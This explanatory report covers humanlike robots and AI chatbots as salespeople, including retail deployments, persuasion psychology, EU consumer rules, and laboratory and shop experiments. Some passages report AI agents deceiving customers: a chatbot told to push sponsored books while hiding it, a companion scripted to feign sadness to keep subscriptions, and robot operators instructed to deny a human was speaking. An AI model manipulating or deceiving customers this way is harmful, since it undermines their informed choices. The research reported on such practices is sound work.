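# Humanlike robots and AI agents as salespeople: their influence on customers and the sales rules that apply

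## What humanlike sales agents are and why they raise legal questions

A humanlike sales agent is a machine that sells or recommends products while showing human traits such as a body, a face, a voice, a name or emotions. Retailers use them in shops, on websites and over the phone. The main consumer laws that apply to them let customers cancel a purchase, prohibit unfair selling, and require sellers to disclose certain information.

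One of these machines, the half-size humanoid Lingxi X2 from the robot maker Agibot, was introduced on 28 September 2026 in an Aishida cookware shop in Wenling, a city in eastern China. According to 证券时报's *智元与爱仕达合作落地 机器人灵犀X2入驻爱仕达百家门店*, a report in the Chinese financial daily Securities Times, the robot greets customers, asks how many people live in the household, how they usually cook and what they want to spend, and then recommends a pot. A human salesperson takes over for discounts, stock and closing the sale. Matching a customer to a pot takes about 30 seconds, according to 浦东观察's *“浦东智造”硅基伙伴，“叩响”大众日常生活大门* (2026), a news report from Shanghai's Pudong district.

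A good human assistant would ask the same questions, and they are hard to object to, but the company's next plan raises difficulties. In 中华网's *一口锅与一台机器人的相遇* (2026), a promotional article on a Chinese news portal, Aishida's chairman Chen Helin describes a plan to take robots into 100,000 residential compounds over three years, where they would explain the dangers of old pots and recommend new ones. A customer who buys a pot in the shop and a neighbour who buys the same pot from the same robot in the square below their flats may have different rights under laws like the EU's, which treat the two places differently.

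A sale like this raises three separate questions: whether the robot changed what the customer bought, whether the change left the customer worse off, and whether any rule applies. For example, a robot can sell many pots to people who are glad to have them, and a shop can break the law even if its robot persuades nobody.

### What the customer meets

Humanlike sales agents differ in what the customer encounters, and some have bodies. Aishida has put 100 robots into 100 of its shops, where they greet shoppers and recommend pots and pans, according to Xinhua's *Humanoid robots as your new cookware shopping buddy* (2026). The robots serve real customers, but Aishida calls its shops a testing ground and expects to spend six months to a year refining the software. SenseMartGo, a small chain of convenience stores in Shanghai run by a subsidiary of the AI company SenseTime, is a clearer example of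 commercial use. People.cn's *Humanoider Roboter „beginnt seinen Job“ als Ladenangestellter in Shanghai* (2026) describes a robot there that welcomes customers, recommends products, takes payment, makes coffee and popcorn, and entertains the queue with old poems and jokes.

Many shop robots do much less selling than that. Four shops with wheeled humanoid assistants opened in the Chinese city of Hefei in August 2026. Xinhua's *Wheeled robot shop assistants now serve customers in China's Hefei* (2026) describes the robots recognising goods, picking them up and handing them over. A robot that fetches a bottle of water the customer has already chosen has a humanlike body but little opportunity to persuade. Hong Kong may soon have a similar shop, as Landymore's *A New Store in Hong Kong Has No Human Employees* (2026) reports plans for a 24-hour convenience store that a single humanoid would manage.

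Two recent trials count as pilots. On 2 and 3 November 2026, six Agibot robots worked for 24 hours in an open Shanghai shop during a live broadcast. In *Sześć humanoidów trafiło do sklepu*, Łysoń (2026) reports the company's count of 1,730 completed tasks, 683 of which involved greeting or serving customers, and asks how much of the work the robots did on their own. This matters for selling because a customer who talks to a robot with a remote human operator is talking to a person. Denmark's largest retailer is training humanoids for night shifts, but Euronews' *Night-shift robots* (2026) describes them restocking shelves while the shop is quiet, so they are not sales agents.

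On a screen, a sales agent's body is an avatar, an animated figure with a face. The use of avatars is most advanced in Chinese livestream shopping, where a presenter sells goods to a live audience through an app. In June 2025, digital doubles of the entrepreneur Luo Yonghao and a co-host presented products for several hours on a platform of the search company Baidu, which put the session's sales at about 55 million yuan. The avatars had the looks and mannerisms of people the audience already knew.

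Some sales agents have a synthetic voice but no picture. By August 2025, the American fast-food chain Taco Bell was using voice systems to take orders at more than 500 drive-throughs. Such a system can easily suggest additions to an order, and a customer with another car waiting behind has little time to consider them.

Text chatbots are the cheapest kind to run and probably the kind most customers will meet first. The electronics retailer Best Buy has a chatbot called Ask Blue that answers shopping questions and directs people to customer support (Wassel, 2026, *Best Buy emphasizes expert support with AI shopping assistant*). Amazon's assistant, Alexa for Shopping, has begun to work by text message, so its messages appear in the same list as those from friends. As of November, only selected US customers had this service, but Amazon planned to widen access within weeks (James, 2026, *Amazon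 debuts text-to-shop AI agent feature*).

The last type is the companion app, a chatbot that people use for friendship or romance. The agent itself is often the product. Replika, for example, offers a free companion and charges a subscription for a fuller version of the relationship, so users who become attached to the companion have a reason to pay. Physical companions are also coming to market. *Chery's AiMOGA opens global pre-orders for MOBO home companion humanoid* (Monika, 2026) describes a robot 0.9 metres tall that tells stories to children and talks with older relatives. The article mentions no plan to sell other goods through the robot, but anyone who did so would be placing a sales agent in the customer's home.

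### Four terms for what these agents do

Embodiment means having a physical body in the same place as the customer. Aishida's robot, Aibao, is embodied, but Luo Yonghao's digital double is not, however lifelike it looks, and neither is a voice at a drive-through.

In the literature, "anthropomorphism" means both people's tendency to attribute human qualities to a machine and design that invites them to do so. Aishida's company pinned a staff badge on its robot, Aibao, and gave it a pet name, which is an example of the second. Whether shoppers then attributed feelings or opinions to Aibao is a separate question that only the shoppers could answer.

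Social presence is the feeling of being with another social being. Because it is something the customer experiences, it cannot be determined from the machine's specifications. A chatbot with no body may produce much more of it over weeks of conversation than a humanoid robot that only hands over water.

Persuasive leverage is the change that a feature of the agent causes in customers' choices, compared with the same sale without that feature. *AI人形機械人進駐廚具門市 人機協同帶動銷售增長* (2026), a report in the Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao Daily (星島日報), gives an average sales increase of 39% across the hundred shops during a three-day trial of Aishida's robots, but does not state the baseline. Aishida had launched a trade-in campaign for old pots in the same shops at the same time, and the robots were handing out coupons. The 39% therefore includes any effects of the robots, the coupons, the campaign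 and the crowds that came to look. The robots' humanlike manner may account for most of the increase or none of it. Measuring the leverage of the voice, for example, would require a comparison with matching shops that ran the same campaign with a silent robot.

### Why a human manner might sell

Experiments on these agents draw on three older ideas from psychology and marketing. They do not all point the same way.

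Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued in *The Media Equation* (1996) that people apply social rules to computers without deciding to. In one of their experiments, participants worked with a computer and then rated its performance. Those who entered their ratings on the same computer rated it more favourably than those who used a different computer or paper, as if they were being polite to it. Participants denied doing this. The finding suggests that a customer who has just answered five friendly questions from a robot may feel awkward walking away, even while knowing that the robot will not mind. If the response is automatic, telling customers that they are dealing with a machine may do little to prevent it.

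According to the elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s, people judge a message by its arguments when they have the motive and ability to think about it, and otherwise rely on cues such as the speaker's expertise or likeability. Petty, Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman showed this in 1981 by playing students a recorded argument for a compulsory final exam. Students who believed the exam would affect them responded mainly to the quality of the arguments, while those who believed it would be introduced ten years later responded mainly to whether the speaker was an expert.

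A face or a cheerful voice is normally a cue, so the model predicts that it will influence customers more when they buy popcorn than when they choose a car. But a striking robot may also attract attention, and customers who pay attention weigh the arguments more carefully, which makes a good product easier to sell and a bad one harder. Critics have complained that a theory is hard to refute if it lets the same feature play several roles, and the complaint has some force here. To learn something from the model, experimenters have to say beforehand which role they expect the robot's face to play.

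Marian Friestad and Peter Wright's persuasion knowledge model, from 1994, holds that people learn over a lifetime how sellers operate, and that recognising a sales tactic changes what it means to them. A compliment on a jacket, for example, is less pleasant once the customer realises it came from someone paid to sell the jacket. People then usually discount the message or resist it, though Friestad and Wright allowed that they may also go along with a tactic that seems fair. Adults have had decades of practice with human salespeople but almost none with a small robot that asks after their family, so they might take longer to recognise the robot as a seller. Alternatively, a staff badge and a sales patter might make them wary at once, in which case the humanlike manner would cost the shop money.

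A humanlike manner can raise sales by prompting customers to apply the social rules that Reeves and Nass described, or lower them by arousing the suspicion that Friestad and Wright described. Theory alone is not enough to predict which effect will be stronger in a given shop.

### Persuasion, manipulation and harm

If an agent changes what people buy, it matters how. In this report, persuasion is influence that customers can recognise and weigh. Manipulation is influence that works because it is hidden from their judgement or bypasses it. Harm is an outcome in which the customer ends up worse off.

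*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment that contains the first two almost side by side. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the titles in a real Kindle catalogue as sponsored, then had frequent e-book readers each choose a title, many with a chatbot's help. In one version, the chatbot promoted the sponsored titles, and a warning and a "Sponsored" label made this plain to participants. More than half chose a sponsored book. This is persuasion, because participants had the information they needed to discount the advice.

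In another version, the researchers told the chatbot to push the same titles and conceal that it was doing so, which is manipulation. This influenced about 41% of people, compared with 55% for the open version. The concealed version was still more objectionable, so how well manipulation works is a poor measure of how objectionable it is.

Neither version proves harm. Participants could keep their book or swap it for a dollar, and they kept it about as often whether or not the chatbot had tried to persuade them. But the sponsored titles were picked at random, so a sponsored book was on average as good as any other. That may not be true at a retailer that promotes its highest-margin products, so the result may not apply there.

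*Retail & Consumer*, an overview of AI agents in shops by the law firm Bird & Bird, gives a simple hypothetical example of harm. A customer-service agent wrongly tells a customer that the 14-day period for withdrawing from a purchase has expired. The customer believes the agent and loses the refund, even though nobody has steered a choice between products and the error may be an unintentional malfunction.

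Humanlike traits are hard to classify in this scheme, because a friendly face neither gives a reason to buy a pot nor hides anything. A workable test is whether the influence depends on the customer's not knowing about it. A broader test, under which every influence that works without giving reasons bypasses the customer's judgement, would also make manipulation of shop music and most good window displays. A robot's joke easily passes the narrower test, but a companion that says it is sad when a customer cancels a subscription, following a script meant to keep the payments coming, probably fails.

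### Three kinds of sales rule

A right to cancel, which EU law calls the right of withdrawal, gives the customer a fixed cooling-off period in which to undo a purchase without giving a reason. It generally depends on where and how the sale took place, not on how charming the seller was. Selling in a compound's square directly raises the question of where the sale took place, because EU law gives special treatment to off-premises contracts, which are broadly those made with the trader physically present somewhere other than the trader's business premises. When that rule took shape, the trader physically present was a person at the door, and it is unclear whether a robot can take that person's place.

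Bans on unfair practices concern the seller's conduct. In the EU the main instrument is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, and Bird & Bird lists things an AI agent might do that could breach it, such as showing a countdown timer or telling a customer "You deserve this". A dark pattern is a design that deceives or pressures people into choices they would not otherwise make. Undue influence, in EU law, means using a position of power to apply pressure that significantly limits a consumer's ability to make an informed decision. Lawyers have examples of both from websites and doorstep sellers, but it is much less clear how to treat an agent that customers enjoy talking to and that applies no identifiable pressure.

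Duties to disclose take two forms, which people often confuse. Identity disclosure means telling customers that they are dealing with a machine, and the EU's AI Act requires it unless this is obvious. Commercial disclosure means telling them that the agent is promoting something, and for whom. The need for each varies with the agent. Customers can see that a half-size robot in an Aishida shop is a machine and that it is recommending Aishida's pots, so it has little need for either disclosure. A voice on the telephone may have a strong need for identity disclosure. The chatbot in the book experiment needed commercial disclosure, since participants could know they were talking to software without knowing that it favoured certain titles.

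The machine does not bear these duties itself. Bird & Bird expects the law to treat an agent as an extension of the business that uses it to sell, however independently the agent acts. That business is the deployer, which consumer law usually calls the trader or seller.

### An order for judging an agent

Several legal answers depend on details that the phrase "a humanoid robot" leaves out, so anyone judging a particular agent should describe it before turning to the statutes. For the robot that Aishida would like to send into housing compounds, one needs to know whether it speaks, what it says about old pots, whether a person is steering it, where the sale closes and on whose device.

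The next step is to look at the evidence on those features. A finding about a robot's physical presence is of little use for understanding a chatbot with a pet name, and a study of what people choose from a catalogue may not apply to a cookware demonstration in front of the neighbours.

The next step is to measure the agent's effect in the case at hand by comparing it with the same sale without the suspect feature. Published experiments can suggest what to look for, but they cannot show a consumer official how many residents bought a pot they would not otherwise have bought. The deployer's own sales records are usually the best evidence of that.

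Each kind of rule needs a separate check because the proof required differs. A customer who has a right to cancel can use it without evidence that the robot influenced anyone. An unfair-practice case depends on whether the conduct was likely to change an average consumer's decisions. A missing disclosure may be a breach even if hardly anyone would have read it.

The choice of safeguards comes last because it depends on the problem found. If residents did not realise that the robot's safety talk was a sales pitch, the company can have the robot say so at the start. If they knew it was a sales pitch but bought in a hurry because the neighbours were watching, a notice will not help them much, but time to change their minds might.

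## What laboratory experiments show about a robot's physical presence

Laboratory experiments can separate influences that a shop trial like Aishida's mixes together. Researchers change one feature of the robot and measure compliance, or how often people do what the robot asks or suggests. Most of the experiments involve puzzles, games and donations, and very few involve buying anything. They are therefore better at showing that a feature can influence people than at showing how much it would increase a shop's sales.

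### Being in the room

A robot's physical presence might matter because a robot in the room is harder to ignore than a screen, so people pay more attention to its message. The robot might also feel like company, and people in company tend to greet each other, keep a polite distance and find it awkward to refuse a request.

Researchers at Yale University asked people to move books with a humanoid robot, either beside it or over a live video feed. Both groups greeted the robot and cooperated readily. When it made an odd request, to put a pile of books in the rubbish bin, people were more likely to comply if they were in the room with it. They also gave it more personal space. The difference remained when the researchers added three-dimensional information to make the robot's gestures clear, which suggests that people watching on video had not simply misread its pointing on a flat screen.

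The robot's physical presence made a difference only when people had a reason to hesitate. Shoppers who came in for a frying pan have little reason to resist a suggestion, so a screen might work nearly as well. Presence probably matters more when the robot asks customers to do something they would otherwise question, such as replace a pot that still works.

An experiment that Sara Kiesler and her colleagues published in 2008 tested something closer to a product choice. Participants received the same health advice from a robot in the room, a robot on video or an on-screen character, and then chose a snack. Those who met the robot in person were more likely to choose a healthy one.

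*The benefit of being physically present* (Li, 2015) surveyed 33 experiments of this type. Robots were generally more persuasive when they shared a room with people than when people saw them on a screen. People responded in much the same way to real robots and animated characters when both appeared on a screen, so having a real machine at the other end of a video link seems to matter little. Li recorded the direction of each result but did not pool effect sizes, so the survey does not estimate how much physical presence adds.

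*The Robot Made Me Do It* (Hanoch, Arvizzigno and colleagues, 2021) tests whether a robot's presence is enough to influence people. In the experiment, 180 psychology students played a computer game in which each key press pumps up a balloon and earns a penny. Players can collect their money at any time, but they lose that balloon's earnings if it bursts. A third of the students played alone. Another third played beside Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.2 metres tall, which gave the instructions and then kept quiet. With the remaining third, Pepper gave the instructions and also urged players on with lines like "Why did you stop pumping?" when they stopped before 50 pumps or the balloon burst.

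The quiet robot made almost no difference to how students played. Students with the encouraging robot had a median number of pumps 1.23 times that of students who played alone, and a median number of burst balloons 1.38 times as high. Students who played alone became more cautious after a burst, while those with the encouraging robot carried on as before.

The extremely small p-values for pumps overstate the certainty, because they come from a Poisson regression, which in its basic form assumes that people differ from one another no more than random counts would. Real players differ far more than that. The comparison of earnings with playing alone (p = 0.02) is a better guide, and it still points to a real effect.

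Encouraged students earned about 20% more than those who played alone. The robot's encouragement was profitable because each balloon was equally likely to burst at any pump from 1 to 128. A player who plans to stop after *n* pumps can therefore expect *n* × (128 − *n*) / 128 pence per balloon, which is highest at 64 pumps. Stopping at 30 pumps earns about 23p on average and stopping at 50 earns about 30p, so most cautious players gain by pumping more. The same encouragement would have cost them money if the balloons had been set to burst sooner.

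The experiment does not show whether the robot's body mattered, because no group got the same encouragement from a loudspeaker or a line of text. *The Physical Presence of a Robot Tutor Increases Cognitive Learning Gains* reports a study that tested this more directly. Its 100 participants solved puzzles with no advice, with random advice from a robot, or with personalised advice from the robot's voice alone, a video of the robot or the robot itself. Those with the robot in the room improved most. The study measured learning, but a retailer could use the same comparison to find out whether the robot's body or its sales pitch influences customers.

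A later balloon experiment, *Customisation's impact on strengthening affective bonds and decision-making with socially assistive robots*, tested whether people take more risks with a robot they have customised. Customising made no significant difference among the 56 participants in this analysis. They pumped about half a standard deviation more with the robot than in a game without it. But the game with the robot always came second, so practice may explain some of the increase.

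### Gaze, gesture and voice

A robot that looks at a customer shows where its attention is, and one that points can direct the customer's attention to a product. Tone of voice can make a claim sound confident or doubtful. If people treat robots as they treat other people, gaze, pointing and tone of voice should all help a robot persuade.

In *Designing persuasive robots*, Chidambaram, Chiang and Mutlu (2012) tested whether nonverbal cues make a robot more persuasive. Thirty-two participants ranked items by their usefulness for surviving in a desert while a robot suggested changes. The robot used vocal cues such as intonation, bodily cues such as gaze and gesture, both, or neither. People followed its suggestions significantly more when it used nonverbal cues, and bodily cues worked better than vocal ones. With so few people across four versions of the robot, the advantage of bodily over vocal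 cues is much less certain than the general finding that nonverbal cues help.

Later work gives clearer evidence that gaze makes robots persuasive than that gesture does. *A Systematic Review of Experimental Work on Persuasive Social Robots* (2022) covers 54 papers and found that robots with more interactive cues were generally more persuasive, although gestures had only marginal effects. Studies that combined gaze with gesture had conflicting results on whether the two reinforce each other. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to a Credible and Socially Present Robot* (Xu, Chen and You, 2023) describes an experiment in which a robot that made eye contact put more moral pressure on people to donate than one that did not. In a shop, that pressure could lead customers to buy a product they did not want, or to walk away from the robot.

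The evidence on voices is mixed. Xu and his co-authors cite one experiment in which people trusted a robot more when it had a human voice, and another in which people found a purely synthetic voice more pleasant than a mix of human and synthetic speech. People were also less willing to share private information with an on-screen agent when its voice and face did not match, such as a human voice with a machinelike face. A retailer that gives a plainly mechanical robot a warm human voice may not get the benefit it expects.

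How certain a robot sounds may matter more than how human it sounds. In Gonzalez-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi's *Sense and Sensibility* (2025), high-school students found a robot most convincing when the researchers portrayed it as certain. The researchers recommend that educational robots match the certainty they display to the reliability of their information. The same advice would suit a robot that warns residents about old pots, since few of them could check the claim on the spot.

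### Apparent gender

Most humanoid robots have no obvious sex, but a voice is enough to suggest one, and listeners may then apply their stereotypes about men and women. Siegel, Breazeal and Norton tested this at the Museum of Science in Boston (*Persuasive Robotics*, 2009). They gave visitors five dollars for taking part, then had a humanoid robot talk for about five minutes and ask them to donate some of the money to research. Some visitors heard a recorded male voice and others a recorded female one, with nearly the same script.

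Men were more likely to donate to the robot with the female voice than to the one with the male voice, a statistically significant difference, while women showed little preference. Men gave the female-voiced robot more on average ($2.78 versus $1.96), but that difference was not significant. The researchers also divided the 87 visitors by whether they had come alone, which left about 11 people in each subgroup. Any result that depends on both a visitor's sex and whether they came alone is therefore weak evidence until someone repeats it.

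Bystanders seem to have mattered in the museum too. People were more likely to donate if others saw them shake the robot's hand, according to the project's own summary, MIT Media Lab's *Persuasive Robotics*. This is relevant to Aishida's plan to sell in housing compounds, where the onlookers would be neighbours. Having the robot ask visitors simple questions, to make it more interactive, barely changed how much they gave.

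A more recent pair of studies on service robots in hospitality found an effect mainly among customers who felt they had little power. In this group, robots with male characteristics were more persuasive with women (Neuroscience News, *Robot Gender and Design Influence Customer Choices*). In the second study, 156 American students saw a restaurant robot with a tablet on top that displayed different faces (Hospitality Net, *Gender Characteristics of Service Robots Can Influence Customer Decisions*). "Cute" features such as big eyes and a round face removed the gender difference. In both this work and the museum experiment, any advantage went to a robot of the opposite sex, and only with some people, so neither gives a retailer a reason to choose one voice for everyone.

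### Authority

In *Persuasive robots should avoid authority*, Saunderson and Nejat (2021) tested a robot that tried to persuade people to change their answers in difficult attention and memory tasks. The robot was more persuasive as a peer than as an authority figure, and more persuasive when it offered rewards for correct answers than when it imposed penalties for wrong ones. An official title may therefore not earn a robot the obedience that people often give doctors and managers because of their roles.

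The 32 participants were aged 18 to 41, according to Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?*, and the researchers randomly assigned half to each version of the experiment. In the authority version, Pepper ran the experiment and Saunderson was not in the room. In the peer version, he introduced himself as the experimenter and Pepper as a helper. The versions therefore differed in whether a person was in charge as well as in the robot's title, so some of the robot's success as a peer may have come from the human who vouched for it. Men seemed to resist the authoritative robot particularly strongly, according to U of T Engineering News' *Humanoid robots that behave with less authority are more persuasive*.

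If the result carries over to shops, a robot that helps a human salesperson, as Aishida's robots do, would persuade more customers than one that runs the shop. Customers would also find it harder to guard against, because people do not expect pressure from a helper. Young (2021), in *Danger! This robot may be trying to manipulate you*, a commentary in the same issue of *Science Robotics*, warns that humanlike design can make robots dangerously persuasive. Saunderson and Nejat's finding does not contradict this, since the more persuasive robot in their experiment was the friendlier one.

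### Emotion and approach in a sale

Two sets of experiments concern selling itself, and in both a more social robot did worse. *Emotional vs Rational Robot Shopping Assistants* describes the first, which was run by the Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions (NIM), a German research institute. Its researchers built a robot salesperson called Saleshat by connecting Furhat, a robot with an expressive face, to OpenAI's language model GPT-4. More than 100 people talked to it in a laboratory about Bluetooth speakers. With some, it used language and facial expressions intended to evoke positive emotions, while with others it presented the facts plainly.

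People who met the emotional version of the robot reported being less likely to buy, though the institute does not give the size of the difference. Displayed emotion could help a seller by making customers like the robot, or hurt by making the sales tactic obvious, and here it seems to have hurt. Differences in trust did not seem to explain the result, so customers may have believed both robots equally and still found the emotional one off-putting. That would fit Friestad and Wright's account of how people react when they recognise a sales tactic, although the experiment did not test this directly.

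Saleshat shows how two sales styles compare but provides little evidence on whether a robot sells more than a shelf label. The participants also spent no money. People who tell a researcher they would probably buy a speaker may never do so, and a charming robot could in principle prompt more impulse purchases than its ratings suggest.

The other experiments concern how a robot starts the conversation. A mobile robot can approach customers, as human salespeople often do. Yang, Garnier and Djelassi tested the effect in *"Robot, don't approach me!"* (2025) by varying how close the robot came, how much initiative it took and how autonomous it was, and by comparing it with a human salesperson. NEOMA (2026), the French business school where Yang works, has summarised the study.

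People found an approaching robot more intrusive than an approaching human. They were also more inclined to avoid it, for example by not asking for advice or by wanting to leave the shop. The researchers attribute this to a robot's movements being harder to predict, which makes its approach feel more like an invasion of personal space. This explanation fits the behavior of the Yale participants, who gave a robot in the room more space than one on a screen.

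People responded better to a robot that stayed in place and did not start the conversation, or to a mobile one that interacted only when asked. They felt less invaded and more satisfied when they had a clear chance to decline. Having a human salesperson nearby did not make the robot's approach feel less intrusive, but customers were most satisfied when the robot stayed in place and a human was available.

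Neither experiment measured sales. Together they suggest that extra social pressure from a robot can make people less willing to buy, the opposite of what many people who worry about humanlike sellers assume. But customers who dislike pressure can still give in to it, especially if they find it hard to leave. A robot that puts off nine shoppers and pressures the tenth into buying would look ineffective in these results but could still do harm.

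### What the pooled studies measure

Single experiments with a few dozen people are easy to over-interpret, so reviews that combine them are useful. The 2022 review of persuasive robots found that a robot's presence, its interactive cues and the context had fairly consistent effects. Results were mixed for social character, which includes gender and trustworthiness, and for persuasive strategies borrowed from human salespeople and negotiators, such as making a small request before a larger one. Robots generally persuaded people better than pamphlets or kiosks did. The findings were mixed when robots were compared with virtual agents and human persuaders, which is a less favourable picture of physical presence than Li's.

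Xu and colleagues ran two meta-analyses, which average the effect sizes of many studies. One covered the feeling of social presence (25 effects, about 2,500 people) and the other covered trust (44 effects, about 4,100 people). Humanlike features had small effects overall, but changes to a robot's face and movement had medium to large ones. These are effects on how people feel about the robot, and a feature that raises trust may not raise sales. The Saleshat result suggests that a feature can also affect willingness to buy without changing trust.

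Esterwood, Guan and colleagues (2025) present the most direct challenge to the importance of physical presence in *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?*. They collected 34 studies that compared a physical robot in the same place as the participant with a version of the same robot on a screen or in virtual reality. They found no significant difference in anthropomorphism, social presence or engagement, the three outcomes they analysed. In the table, a correlation of zero means the two kinds of robot scored the same.

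| Outcome | Studies pooled | Participants | Average correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphism | 11 | 642 | −0.02 | −0.18 to 0.15 |
| Social presence | 9 | 376 | −0.12 | −0.41 to 0.16 |
| Engagement | 9 | 402 | −0.19 | −0.41 to 0.04 |

For anthropomorphism, the interval is narrow enough to make a large average difference unlikely. For social presence and engagement, it runs from a moderately strong correlation in one direction to a weak or negligible one in the other. These data are compatible with either no difference or one that a retailer would care about. Results also varied between studies much more than chance would explain, so a single average may combine settings where presence matters with settings where it does not. Esterwood and colleagues make the same point and recommend that researchers look for those settings.

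Even a precise null result on anthropomorphism and social presence would not settle whether a robot in the room gets more compliance, because compliance is behavior and those two are mostly measured with questionnaires. In the balloon experiment, for example, students rated the encouraging robot and the quiet robot about equally (3.40 and 3.34 out of 5), yet only the encouraging one changed how they played. An earlier meta-analysis by Roesler and colleagues, which Esterwood's team cites, found that physical robots did better on objective measures but no better on subjective ones.

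A robot's physical presence might also influence customers without making it seem more human. A robot that blocks the aisle or holds out a coupon can affect a shopper who sees it as just a machine. A survey showing that customers did not find such a robot humanlike therefore gives an official judging it only weak evidence that it did not influence them.

### From the laboratory to the shop

The most obvious weakness is small sample size. An experiment that compares two groups of 16 people can reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more, unless repeated measurements make it more precise. Effects in real selling are usually much smaller. When a small experiment finds a significant effect, it probably overestimates the size, because only large estimates reach significance in a small sample. A lawyer who wants to show that a robot's voice or title changed customers'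 decisions should not rely on effect sizes from these studies.

Another problem is that the money in these experiments was unlike the money customers spend. Hanoch's students played for pennies, and the museum's visitors gave away money they had received a few minutes earlier, which is easier to part with than wages. In the 2022 review, 64% of the research used artificial tasks with no particular application, such as survival games. Some newer work is more practical. *Designing Persuasive Social Robots for Health Behavior Change* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 39 studies of robots that encouraged people to exercise, eat better or take their medicine, 30 of them published in 2019 or later. Choosing a drink on a robot's advice is closer to shopping than ranking desert supplies is, but a robot that encourages people to drink water has no profit at stake.

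Novelty could distort the results in either direction. People who have never met a robot may listen out of curiosity, and that advantage should fade. They may also find its approach unsettling, as Yang's participants did, and then get used to it. A single session can't show which change will be larger. Sessions in the 2022 review typically lasted between half an hour and two hours, and only two of the field studies followed people for longer, one for six weeks and the other for six months.

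Most of the laboratory studies in the review used a hidden operator to control the robot, and Hanoch's Pepper, which ran on its own, followed a script. These methods keep every participant's experience similar, but they leave out a modern sales robot's ability to answer objections and adapt its pitch to the customer. Saleshat is an exception because a language model produced its conversation, though models newer than GPT-4 are much better at this. Experiments with scripted robots may therefore understate how much a current robot's speech influences customers, but they are still reasonable evidence about the effects of its body or gaze.

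Laboratory participants have also agreed to sit with the robot, whereas shop customers can walk past it. Most compliance experiments measure how well a robot persuades people who are already listening, but a shop's sales also depend on how many customers stop. Suppose a pushy robot raises the share of listeners who buy from 10% to 15% but cuts the number who stop from 100 to 50. It will make seven or eight sales, where a quieter robot would have made ten. The compliance experiments are relevant to the first effect and Yang, Garnier and Djelassi's to the second, but only a trial with customers who are free to walk past can measure both.

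## What happened when robots sold in real shops

Some people who walk past a shop stop, some of those go in, and a few buy, sometimes with a clerk's help. A robot can change one of these steps without changing the next, so a trial that counts only the people who stop can make a robot look successful when revenue is no higher than usual.

### Twelve days at a bedding shop

*From Metrics to Meaning* (Song, Okafuji and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that counted every step of the sales process at a Japanese mattress and pillow shop. The researchers put Sota, a childlike robot 28 centimetres tall, at the entrance with a sample pillow for people to touch. Sota held short conversations about the products using a language model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. The trial ran for four days without the robot, four with it, and four with it on a white display stand about 1.7 metres tall. The researchers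 alternated these arrangements to balance weekdays and weekends, and the same promotion ran throughout.

They then counted people on video. Percentages in the table are shares of the people who stopped, unless the row says otherwise. The counts for the middle steps are calculated from the published percentages.

| Step | No robot | Robot | Robot on stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walked past | 20,180 | 21,938 | 20,035 |
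| Stopped (share of passers-by) | 147 (0.73%) | 328 (1.50%) | 497 (2.48%) |
| Had a clerk come up to them | 29 (19.73%) | 44 (13.41%) | 24 (4.83%) |
| Entered the shop | 47 (31.97%) | 66 (20.12%) | 47 (9.46%) |
| Entered right after a clerk's approach | 13 (8.84%) | 5 (1.52%) | 4 (0.80%) |
| Got more than 30 seconds of a clerk's help inside | 27 (18.37%) | 20 (6.10%) | 20 (4.02%) |
| Bought | 17 (11.56%) | 18 (5.49%) | 13 (2.62%) |
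| Bought (share of passers-by) | 0.084% | 0.082% | 0.065% |

The robot doubled the share of people who stopped, and the stand more than tripled it. Purchases per passer-by hardly changed, so the robot does not appear to have driven buyers away, although purchases per person who stopped fell by half with the robot and by half again with the stand.

The two measures differ because the robot changed the number of people who stopped. If it had only attracted onlookers who were never going to buy a pillow, the usual 17 sales would have given rates of 5.2% among 328 people and 3.4% among 497, compared with 5.49% and 2.62% in the trial. Most of the fall in the rate therefore comes from dividing sales by a larger number of people.

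The rate per passer-by matters more to a retailer, since the robot has little control over how many people walk down the street. That rate shows no gain, but there were too few sales to rule one out. For the robot without the stand, the counts are consistent with anything from about half as many sales to nearly twice as many.

Many of the extra onlookers were children. Groups made up only of children were 2.72% of those that stopped without the robot, 28.96% with the robot, and 40.24% with the robot on its stand. The share of groups with only adults fell from 76.19% to 24.70% and 17.91%. The number of these groups also fell, from 112 to 81 and 89, so the extra children were not the only reason for the lower share. Some adults may have avoided a doorway full of children, or avoided the robot itself, but it is unclear from the video counts which. One clerk said that "children don't buy beds",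 and the manager said he did not want child traffic.

The clerks also behaved differently. The researchers had let them decide when to approach customers, and interviewed six of them afterwards. They did not like to interrupt a customer who was talking to the robot, and because it sometimes paused before replying or misheard people, it was hard to find a gap in the conversation. One clerk waited until a child had lost interest in the robot before stepping in. Clerks also lost enthusiasm when they saw how few of the onlookers wanted bedding.

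The percentages make this retreat look larger than it was, because clerks approached more people when the robot stood there without its stand (44) than when there was no robot (29). The clearer sign of the retreat is that only five people went in straight after a clerk approached them, compared with 13 before. More people entered the shop, 66 against 47, but fewer tried the products with a clerk's help. Mattresses there can cost 400,000 to 500,000 yen and a demonstration usually comes before the sale, so the lost demonstrations may have cancelled out the benefit of the extra visitors.

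The stand made matters worse because people could ask a question, squeeze the pillow and leave satisfied without entering the shop.

### The trials that reported higher sales

Earlier trials had been more encouraging. *New Comer in the Bakery Store* (Song, Baba and colleagues, 2024) reviews several, including an android in a department store, a humanoid outside a chocolate shop and the team's own work in a bakery.

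In an 11-day trial in July 2021, Song, Baba and colleagues tested two Sota robots in a small Osaka bakery (*Service Robots in a Bakery Shop*, 2022). One stood at the entrance and invited people in, while the other stood inside and recommended six of the 50 or so breads. Average daily sales were 38.7% above the previous year's on the eight days with robots and 12.9% above on the three days without them. The 12.9% increase was close to the bakery's growth the month before.

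Customer numbers rose by about 16% on both kinds of day, so the difference came from what each customer spent. The entrance robot brought in few people. About 3% of the 12,461 passers-by in the filmed sample stopped, and a sixth of those went in, which is roughly 60 of the approximately 540 people who entered during those hours. Most conversations at the door were not about bread.

Inside the shop, customers were more likely to buy a recommended bread the longer the robot spent telling them to look at it or put it on their tray. Each extra second was associated with 1.83 times the odds of a purchase. This could be because the robot pressured customers, or because the hidden operators who spoke through both robots talked longer to customers who already looked hungry. The researchers told the operators not to admit to customers who asked that a person was speaking.

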